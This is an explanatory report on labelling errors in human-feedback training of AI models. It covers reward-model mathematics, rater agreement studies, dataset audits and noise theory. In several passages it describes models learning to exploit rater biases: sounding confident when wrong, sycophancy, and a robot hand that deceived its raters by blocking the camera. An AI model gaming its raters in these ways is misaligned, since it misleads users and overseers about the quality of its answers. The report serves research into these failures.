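# Labelling errors in human feedback and their effect on what training selects

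## How human feedback trains a model, and what counts as a labelling error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise but nobody has managed to write down as a formula, such as whether a reply is helpful or a summary is fair. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in making a chatbot. The people who judge the outputs, usually called raters or annotators, are mostly paid contractors, though companies also collect judgements from ordinary users.

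Some of the raters' judgements are wrong, and these enter training in the same form as the correct ones. Their effect depends a good deal on whether they follow a pattern. Scattered mistakes mostly slow learning, but when mistakes recur under the same conditions, a model can learn the pattern and may end up producing whatever raters wrongly approve of.

### From a judgement to a training signal

A label is a recorded judgement of a model's output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes several kinds: a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single reply, a score from 1 to 5, and a choice between two replies to the same prompt. Developers mostly train on choices. Most later work follows the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which found that people gave comparisons more easily than numerical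 scores in some tasks, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. The raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair.

People are far too slow to judge everything a model produces during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the reward model, on human choices and used it to score the agent's behaviour. Their raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022 became the standard one. OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then used 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

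The reward model gives each output a single number, $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into a prediction about the rater:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points also predicts who wins. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The training program does this by minimising $-\log P$, averaged over all the recorded choices.

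Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model under training (the "policy", when researchers think of it as a rule for choosing outputs) writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher on average. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

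$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that movement. When $\beta$ is small, training optimises strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It rests on a mapping between policies and reward functions, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. Up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, the reward of an output $y$ is

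$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In words, it is a measure of how much more probable the policy $\pi$ makes that output than the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ did. Put this in place of $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the human choices can train the policy directly. Each step widens the gap between the chosen reply and the rejected one, and the step is largest on pairs that the policy still ranks the other way round. (In practice, as Lambert points out, the probabilities of both replies often fall, the rejected one's by more. So it is only roughly true that DPO makes the chosen reply more likely.)

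Many developers now have other models make the comparisons, and for mathematics and code they rely on automatic graders, which are programs or models that score outputs during training. According to Lambert, frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The definitions below apply whether a person, a model or a program produced the label.

### What training selects for

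Training selects for a behaviour only in the sense that the behaviour scores higher than the alternatives and so becomes more probable. In the simpler algorithms, an output becomes more or less probable according to its "advantage", which is its reward minus an average reward. In one version that Lambert describes, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the average for each answer is taken over the rewards of the others.

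Suppose the policy writes four answers, with an approval worth 1 and a rejection worth 0, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the other three. All four are good, but the rater wrongly rejects one. The rejected answer has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, and each of the others has 1 − 2/3 = +1/3. Training then makes the rejected answer less likely, even though the rater only withheld a reward. If instead all four are bad and the rater wrongly approves one, that answer gets +1 and the other three get −1/3 each, just as they would if the approval were correct.

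A false positive is a bad output that is approved or rewarded, and a false negative is a good output that is rejected or left unrewarded. When raters approve or reject outputs one at a time, either error can occur without the other, as in the example. When raters compare two replies, the errors occur together, because a rater who picks the worse reply rewards it and penalises the better one.

### What counts as an error

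In this report, a labelling error is a label that differs from the one the developer's stated standard would require given full information.

Full information matters because an honest, attentive rater can still be wrong without it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images while it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, and the raters could not see the difference. Their labels were still errors, because they were supposed to judge whether the hand was grasping the object.

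Whether a label is an error depends on the stated standard. If raters are supposed to choose the better of two replies, a rater who picks the less wrong of two wrong answers has made no error. But a thumbs up for the same answer would be a false positive if the standard were correctness.

Researchers often use "noise" too broadly, for anything that keeps raters from agreeing. Some of it is plain mistakes. Casper and colleagues mention causes such as time pressure, fading attention and payment per item, which gives raters a reason to work less carefully. Clearer guidelines or a better interface can often reduce such mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the term "annotation error" for labels that raters assign for invalid reasons.

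Careful raters also disagree because they value different things. Two people can read the same joke attentively and differ on whether a chatbot should tell it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should record and analyse this kind of disagreement, since raters must draw on their own beliefs to answer. Such disagreement seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreement came from sources such as underspecified tasks and response style, which are not well described as simple noise.

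Some items have no right answer. A rater comparing two equally good poems still has to choose if there is no way to declare a tie, and some early projects used an eight-point scale with no midpoint. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each clip and dropped pairs that the rater could not compare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on large-scale curation of preference data, concluded that some preferences remain ill-defined or non-universal even under structured labelling protocols.

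When raters disagree, only the mistakes are labelling errors, unless the developer's standard favours one side. If a guideline tells raters to prefer short answers, for example, a sincere preference for long ones becomes an error. The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish between these sources of disagreement. If 60% of raters choose reply A, the fitted gap between the two replies' scores is 0.4 points whether all raters find A slightly better, 60% love it and the rest object to it, or all prefer it but 40% misclicked. Disagreement can cause problems even when no rater has made a mistake. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to produce reward models that relied on spurious features such as text format.

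### Random and systematic errors

A random error is one whose occurrence does not depend on the prompt or the output, once the output's true quality is given. A rater means to click on the left-hand reply and the mouse slips. It could have happened on any pair. Researchers who simulate raters often build in exactly this kind of error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, includes a simulated teacher whose choice the program reverses with a fixed probability. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a human rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip is, which works out at a wrong answer about one time in twenty. (The condition about true quality is there because raters naturally go wrong more often on close calls. The Bradley–Terry formula already expects that.)

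A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt, the output or the rater, so anyone who knew the feature could predict the error. A common example is a rater who trusts confident prose and so tends to pick a fluent wrong answer over a hedged correct one. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can raise their ratings.

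Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, study two more systematic errors. Length bias is a preference for longer replies regardless of their quality. Sycophancy bias is a preference for replies that agree with or flatter the user, even when those replies are inaccurate or unhelpful. They reproduced length bias in training data by reversing only 6.56% of the labels in favour of longer replies, and sycophancy bias by reversing only 4.17% in favour of more sycophantic ones.

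An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the model can learn to cause. A rater who gets careless after lunch makes predictable mistakes, but the time of day leaves no trace in the text, so the policy can't learn to exploit them and they behave much like mouse slips. If tiredness instead makes the rater favour soothing replies, the policy can learn to be soothing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress shifts raters' preferences in this sort of way, but so far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.

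### One wrong label, from rater to policy

Suppose a user asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. The rater picks reply B, which is wrong but confidently worded, over reply A, which is correct and cautious.

Training the reward model on this label raises B's score and lowers A's. The label's weight depends on what the model has already learned. If A's score is two points higher, the formula predicts that A wins 88% of the time. A label for B then has a weight of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum, while a label for A would have a weight of 0.12. The unexpected label therefore has about seven times the effect of the expected one, even when the unexpected label is a mistake. DPO weights its pairs by the same rule.

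The effect on the scores depends on the other labels. Suppose the labeller chose B because the mouse slipped. Most other comparisons between cautious correct answers and confident wrong ones will then have been labelled correctly, and training on them pulls the scores back. The gap shrinks a little, but the correct answers still score higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how errors like this, which are independent of each other and centred on a stable preference, have less effect as labels accumulate.

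Now suppose the rater chose B because it sounded confident. That rater, and others with the same habit, will have made the same error on many other pairs. These errors all favour confident answers, so they do not cancel out, even if every rater worked alone. Collecting more labels from the same raters only gives a more precise estimate of the bonus for confidence.

The reinforcement learning stage uses the reward model's scores rather than the labels, and an error can grow at this stage. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the exact solution of the objective given earlier, in which ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. As a made-up example, suppose the starting model gives a confident wrong answer 10% of the time and a cautious correct one 90% of the time,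 and the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the optimisation, so with the same labels the wrong answer's share rises to 23% at $\beta = 1$, 45% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 94% at $\beta = 0.2$.

Their general theorem says that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own outputs, it goes together with a high value of that exponential weight. Optimisation of this kind amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create it, so Shapira and colleagues look for the origin in the preference data. (A policy can also exploit accidental flaws in a reward model whose labels were all sound, a problem known as over-optimisation.)

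The shift is small when the starting model almost never produces the behaviour, unless the optimisation is strong. In the example above, a confident wrong answer that starts at 0.1% stays below 0.3% with $\beta = 1$ but climbs to about 13% with $\beta = 0.2$.

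## How often human labels are wrong: agreement studies and audits

Researchers can't count labelling errors directly without a correct label for every item, and developers ask people to judge outputs because they have no such labels. Researchers therefore use substitutes, the oldest and cheapest of which is the agreement rate, or how often two raters give the same label to the same item. Other researchers have used models to flag suspicious labels, shown raters the same item twice, or compared raters' work with that of someone who took more time. The resulting figures range from under 2% to nearly 50%, and much of that spread comes from what each method counts as an error.

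### Agreement in the early datasets

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, two raters preferred the same summary 72% of the time. OpenAI paid the raters by the hour, trained them on a shared set of comparisons, kept only those who reached a minimum level of agreement with its researchers, and sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. On summaries from one model, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the raters 77% of the time, a gap small enough to be chance.

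Researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from a human. Agreement reached about 95% in cases they had discussed. Discussion corrects oversights but also lets one person persuade another, and the 95% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

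OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data. Agreement was 77.3% in a second group, hired to check whether the results held for other people. Only the first group had passed a screening test, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were better.

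*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the lowest of the early agreement figures, about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic had chosen the crowdworkers for how well they wrote, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The figure is based on about 320 comparisons, which Anthropic suspected were a poor sample because its reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. The project's dataset, HH-RLHF, became one of the most widely used, and several of the audits below examine it.

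### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two raters each miss it with probability $e$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. For 77% the figure is 13%, and for 63% it is a little over 24%. (The last conversion is loose, since it assumes that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers were equally error-prone. If the researchers erred 16% of the time, the crowdworkers must have erred about 31% of the time, and if the researchers never erred, 37%.)

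One result in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* allows a rough check of the formula. Using the majority choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts 78% if errors are independent and occur at the rate implied by 72% agreement. The close match doesn't show that the disagreements were errors, because agreement would have risen just as much if raters simply had different tastes and each leaned towards the more popular summary.

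The formula underestimates the error rate when raters make the same mistakes. If the worse reply in 10% of pairs is so fluent that every rater picks it, raters agree perfectly on those pairs. For overall agreement to be 73%, they must disagree more on the rest, which makes the true error rate about 27% instead of 16%. Something like this happened in Anthropic's project. Crowdworkers who had been told to reward only honest replies often preferred replies containing broken web links, and two raters who both fail to click such a link will agree.

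Real disagreement has the opposite effect. If neither reply is better in half of all pairs, and raters split evenly on those, agreement on the other half must be 96% to give the same 73% overall. That implies an error rate of 2% on the pairs that have a right answer, or 1% of all labels. So an agreement rate of 73% is compatible with one wrong label in a hundred and with more than one in four. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement comes from sources such as underspecified tasks and differences over style, which suggests that the formula overstates random errors. Their finding has no bearing on shared errors, because those produce no disagreement.

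### More recent agreement figures

Agreement on open-ended comparisons has not obviously improved since 2020. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, collected four choices per pair from native English speakers with university degrees and approval ratings above 99% on earlier tasks. Agreement between each rater and the other three averaged 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across task categories. An automatic method using GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters 67.4% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. Agreement may have stayed low partly because models have improved. Anthropic found in 2022 that its reward model predicted people's choices less accurately when both replies were good.

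*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' ability to decide for themselves, had 468 crowdworkers score 900 replies. It measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Individual raters reached 0.32 against the average of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 against the human average. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it and the crowdworkers differed. This suggests that many of the human scores were errors, although the researchers were checking a judge they had set up themselves.

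Narrower questions produce much higher agreement. For *BARC-Bench* (2026), three reviewers decided whether AI agents had taken an unsafe action in 300 test runs, using a rubric for each task that defined which actions counted. Each pair of reviewers agreed on 93.3% of runs on average. But all three saw an AI judge's verdict before giving their own, which would tend to pull them towards the same answer. The majority still overruled the judge in 10% of the runs.

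### Models that flag suspect labels

An audit of a finished dataset usually compares each label with a model's prediction. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source tool Cleanlab on five datasets. Cleanlab flags a label if a classifier predicts a different one with enough confidence.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels checked | Share flagged |
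|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The elevenfold gap between the error rates for HH-RLHF and HelpSteer is probably due more to what the datasets record than to how many mistakes they contain. HelpSteer's raters scored single replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4, while HH-RLHF's raters recorded which of two replies won. The 321,600 items in the table are exactly twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF, which suggests that Pan and colleagues split each pair and treated the winner as a good reply and the loser as a bad one. If so, a good reply that narrowly lost counts as bad, and no classifier could tell that from the reply alone. With equal numbers of good and bad labels, a classifier that had learned nothing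 would contradict about half of them. SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, comes close to that at 48%, which may mostly show that votes are hard to predict from the text.

The low figures need to be interpreted just as carefully. This kind of audit finds scattered mistakes much more easily than systematic ones, because the classifier learns from the same labels that it checks. If raters consistently favoured long replies, the classifier would learn to favour them too, and might flag the correct labels. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the 6% reflects GPT-4's consistency more than its accuracy.

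In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF using an open-source reward model already trained on this dataset and others. The model scored the rejected reply above the chosen one in 26% of pairs, even though its training had included the human labels. The researchers then asked GPT-4 Turbo which reply in each pair was more helpful or harmless. When GPT-4 Turbo gave a preference, it agreed with the human rater on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had scored the chosen reply higher both before and after training on HH-RLHF, and on 34% of the pairs where the reward model had scored the rejected reply higher both times.

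Two separately trained models thus tended to disagree with the rater on the same pairs. Wrong labels would explain this, but so would a shared bias, for instance towards eloquent replies. Many pairs may also have had no right answer. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the replies in 73% of the pairs, and Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs and often could not tell the replies apart. The 26% therefore includes near-ties and the reward model's errors as well as human errors. It is close to the 24% that the agreement formula gives for Anthropic's project, but the two numbers measure different things, so neither is evidence for the other.

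### Raters who contradict themselves

Repeated items can reveal rating errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a rater gives the same item two very different scores under the same standard, at least one of them is wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in two datasets of human scores out of 100. In PRISM, which covers conversations with chatbots, 20% of the near-identical items that one person had rated more than once received scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

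In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the most extreme example, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Raters who contradicted themselves more than the median rater gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than those who did so less. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing those raters would not have shifted the scores in one direction if their inconsistency were only random error around a common view. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained only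 on ratings from the more consistent raters.

The original verdicts were not necessarily wrong in 18.6% of cases, because the steadier raters may be too strict. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could also be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The 16.7% figure for reworded prompts comes from only three pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model. Retesting also can't catch a rater who makes the same mistake every time.

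The contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that tiredness and inattention don't fully explain them. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested traits ranging from demographics to psychology, which explained almost none of the differences between raters. They think many people had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot. A rater's state might still matter, as in the stress hypothesis that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, but this is difficult to test on existing data. Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually leave out workload, breaks and what the rater had been reading beforehand. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate or label harmful content, and vendors may move the same workers between that and ranking chatbot replies. If a whole team were under the same strain, its members' ratings might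 all shift in the same direction. Quality checks based on agreement would then miss the problem because agreement would stay high.

### Mistakes that raters share

The surest way to find mistakes that raters share is to have someone else redo the work more carefully. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, did this for factual errors. They instructed models to write some replies assertively and others cautiously, without showing raters these instructions. Crowdworkers then marked which kinds of error each reply contained, and the researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each kind themselves.

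The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive replies. They thought cautious replies contained more factual errors than replies in the models' ordinary style, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. A separate group of crowdworkers gave each reply an overall score, and these scores correlated strongly (0.68) with how assertive the reply sounded. Better replies may also sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that raters were rewarding tone, but the missed factual errors make it likely that tone played a part.

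An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how this happens. Raters saw some replies that a model had written for a different prompt. These replies were irrelevant but no less likely to be true, and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. They still marked these replies as containing more factual errors, as if a bad overall impression had affected every other judgement. The raters were paying attention, since they rated the misplaced reply lower than the one paired with it more than 97% of the time. They also agreed fairly well with each other about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a coefficient that corrects for chance, so neither an attention check nor an agreement rate would have revealed the bias.

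The comparison depends on the researchers' own annotations being right, and Hosking and colleagues say these are not strictly unbiased. They also designed the assertive and cautious instructions themselves. Their models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to current ones. But a model can easily learn to exploit the bias towards confident replies by sounding confident. Testing whether training on human feedback makes models better at misleading their raters requires experiments with real raters.

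### When the model may know more than the grader

So far, people have done the careful second check, but on hard technical questions it increasingly comes from the model being graded. Each question in a physics or mathematics test has an answer key, which acts as a label if an automatic grader uses it in training. If the key is wrong, the grader rejects any correct answer (a false negative) and accepts a wrong one (a false positive) only if the model happens to repeat the expert's mistake.

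For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked leading physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with solutions. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have got several wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and once these were corrected, the model's answer was right in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of corrected solutions. This procedure only catches errors that make the expert and the model disagree, and some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the expert and the model may share a few mistakes.

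A larger audit suggests that faulty keys are common in published tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review questions from six such tests (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test with original questions from experts, the physicists reviewed 98 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt and judged 86 of them faulty. Those 86 make up 43% of the 202 questions in the set. Not all were labelling errors, because while some had a wrong answer in the key, others were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. In CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and liquids, the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and threw out one.

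Removing the faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Humanity's Last Exam set from 47% to 79%. Most of that rise was inevitable, because removing 86 questions that a model always fails would lift a score of 47% to about 82% with no change in the model. The result therefore depends on whether the reviewers, who could see the model's answers, were right about those 86 questions. Ansari and colleagues show that answer keys often penalise correct answers, but their audit of this set could not have found wrong answers marked as correct, because it left out any question where a wrong key matched a wrong answer.

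Judgments about research plans, unlike calculations in physics, often can't be checked. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between pairs of research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only labels in which the researcher reported strong confidence. They estimate that even after these steps, human researchers agree with each other on 77% of the 92 remaining pairs, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Agreement on proposals in general is presumably lower.

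Baig and colleagues count a model as correct when it picks the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. By that definition the researchers as a group can't be wrong, so the 60% doesn't show that the model has worse judgement about which research will succeed. Testing that would require carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results.

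## The theory of random errors: what averages out and at what cost

Agreement studies leave the error rate of human labels very uncertain, but this uncertainty matters less if the errors are random. Labels that are randomly wrong a quarter of the time still favour the same policy as perfect labels, and the main drawback is that training needs more of them.

### The expected label

Suppose raters approve or reject single outputs, with an approval worth 1 and a rejection worth 0. Let $r^*$ be the label that the developer's standard requires. The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the share of bad outputs that raters approve, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the share of good outputs that they reject. A good output then gets an average label of $1-\rho^-$, and a bad one gets $\rho^+$. One formula covers both cases:

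$$\text{expected label} = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

$J$ is the Youden index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses this formula for automatic graders. It works equally well for human graders, as long as their errors depend only on whether the output is good.

If a share $g$ of a policy's outputs are good, its average label is $\rho^+ + Jg$. The difference between two policies' average labels is $J$ times the difference between their shares of good outputs, because $\rho^+$ cancels. The table shows this for policy A, with 90% good outputs, and policy B, with 80%.

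| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Approval of A | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 83% | 76% |
| 70% | 20% | 0.1 | 79% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 51% | 52% |

Policy A comes out ahead whenever $J$ is positive, however small its lead. When $J$ is zero the labels carry no information, and when it is negative the worse policy comes out ahead. $J$ can be zero even if raters aren't guessing. For example, a rater who approves everything has no false negatives but a false positive rate of 100%.

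Since a policy can't predict random errors, the best way for it to earn approvals while $J$ is positive is to produce good outputs.

In comparisons, false positives and false negatives occur together, so one error rate $\varepsilon$ is enough and $J = 1-2\varepsilon$. If correct labels would favour reply A with probability $P$, the recorded labels favour it with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$. This is above one half exactly when $P$ is, so the order of the two replies stays the same, but the gap between them shrinks. With 10% of labels flipped, a reward model fitted by the Bradley–Terry formula reduces a true gap of one point to 0.8 and a gap of three points to 1.8, and it cannot score any pair more than 2.2 points apart.

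### Slower learning, and sometimes a worse end point

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to reinforcement learning. They modelled GRPO, an algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt much as described earlier, but also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. Subtracting the mean reward removes $\rho^+$. For the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, the share $p$ of bad answers changes at the rate

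$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone determines whether bad answers die out or take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change the rate of learning and leave its "fate" alone. Their own trials on programming tasks broadly agree about the sign.

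They estimate that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with perfect labels, which is right early in training. With 25% errors in each direction, their equation gives a factor of 2.1 for cutting the share of bad answers from 50% to 25%. But the factor is nearly five for cutting it from 50% to 1%, and it keeps growing as the share falls further. When labels are perfect and nearly all answers are good, the rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation keeps the updates large. False negatives keep the rewards varying, so the standard deviation stays larger and the updates shrink.

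When training penalises drift from the starting model, random errors also change where it ends. In the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the ratio of good to bad outputs by $e^{1/\beta}$ when labels are perfect, but only by $e^{J/\beta}$ when they contain random errors. If half of the starting model's outputs are bad and $\beta = 0.25$, training ends with 1.8% bad outputs when the labels are perfect and 12% when $J = 0.5$. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) likewise finds that, with random errors, training under a fixed penalty settles at a worse point. Since only the ratio $J/\beta$ matters, a developer who knew $J$ could return to 1.8% in this example by halving $\beta$. A fixed training budget has a similar effect because slower learning leaves the policy further from the end point when the budget runs out.

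### How many more labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how much data a learner needs when every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers, and whose searches sometimes miss a stash. The official has $N$ candidate rules, one of them correct. A rule that is wrong about a share $d$ of travellers disagrees with the search results at a rate of

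$$d(1-\varepsilon) + (1-d)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + d(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The first term counts travellers the rule gets wrong and the search gets right, and the second counts the reverse. The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with the search at rate $\varepsilon$. Requiring a rule to fit every search result would fail, because one faulty search can eliminate the correct rule. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements works for any $\varepsilon$ below one half, given enough data.

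The errors narrow the gap between good rules and bad ones by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. If a quarter of the searches are wrong, a rule with $d = 10\%$ disagrees 30% of the time and the correct rule 25% of the time, so a ten-point gap has become a five-point one. Random scatter in an average only falls with the square root of the number of observations, and halving the gap therefore quadruples the data needed. Angluin and Laird's proof gives a number of labels that is always enough:

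$$m = \frac{2}{d^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk of failure the learner accepts. For a million candidate rules, $d = 10\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the formula gives about 3,500 labels when errors are very rare and 14,000 when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

| Share of labels wrong | Labels needed, relative to almost none wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
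| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

Developers can use the agreement formula from the previous section to measure how many more labels random errors make necessary. If all disagreement between raters comes from independent random errors, $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 73% then means that training needs about 2.2 times as many labels as it would without errors, and agreement of 63% means 3.8 times as many. Developers can afford this many labels, which may partly explain why RLHF works at all with raters who disagree so often.

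Even with enough data, a practical algorithm may not find the best rule. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even for very simple kinds of rule. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that random errors can also cause a large family of boosting algorithms, which combine many weak rules into a strong one, to fail.

### Correcting for known error rates

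Most training algorithms minimise a loss that depends on how confident the model is, not just on how often it disagrees with the labels. The $-\log P$ used to fit reward models is one such loss. Random errors distort that confidence, as the shrinking gaps above show. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to remove the distortion when the error rates are known.

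Let $\ell(1)$ be the loss of the model's prediction if the label is an approval, and $\ell(0)$ its loss if the label is a rejection. The aim is to find substitute losses $\tilde\ell(1)$ and $\tilde\ell(0)$ that equal the true loss once averaged over the rater's errors. There is one condition for good outputs and one for bad:

$$(1-\rho^-)\,\tilde\ell(1) + \rho^-\,\tilde\ell(0) = \ell(1)$$

$$\rho^+\,\tilde\ell(1) + (1-\rho^+)\,\tilde\ell(0) = \ell(0)$$

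Solving this pair of equations gives

$$\tilde\ell(1) = \frac{(1-\rho^+)\,\ell(1) - \rho^-\,\ell(0)}{J}, \qquad \tilde\ell(0) = \frac{(1-\rho^-)\,\ell(0) - \rho^+\,\ell(1)}{J}$$

Suppose the original loss is 0 when the prediction matches the label and 1 when it doesn't, and both error rates are 20%. The corrected loss is then −1/3 for a match and 4/3 for a mismatch. A correct prediction matches the label 80% of the time, so its average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0. The average for a wrong prediction is 1, so both averages equal the losses that perfect labels would have given.

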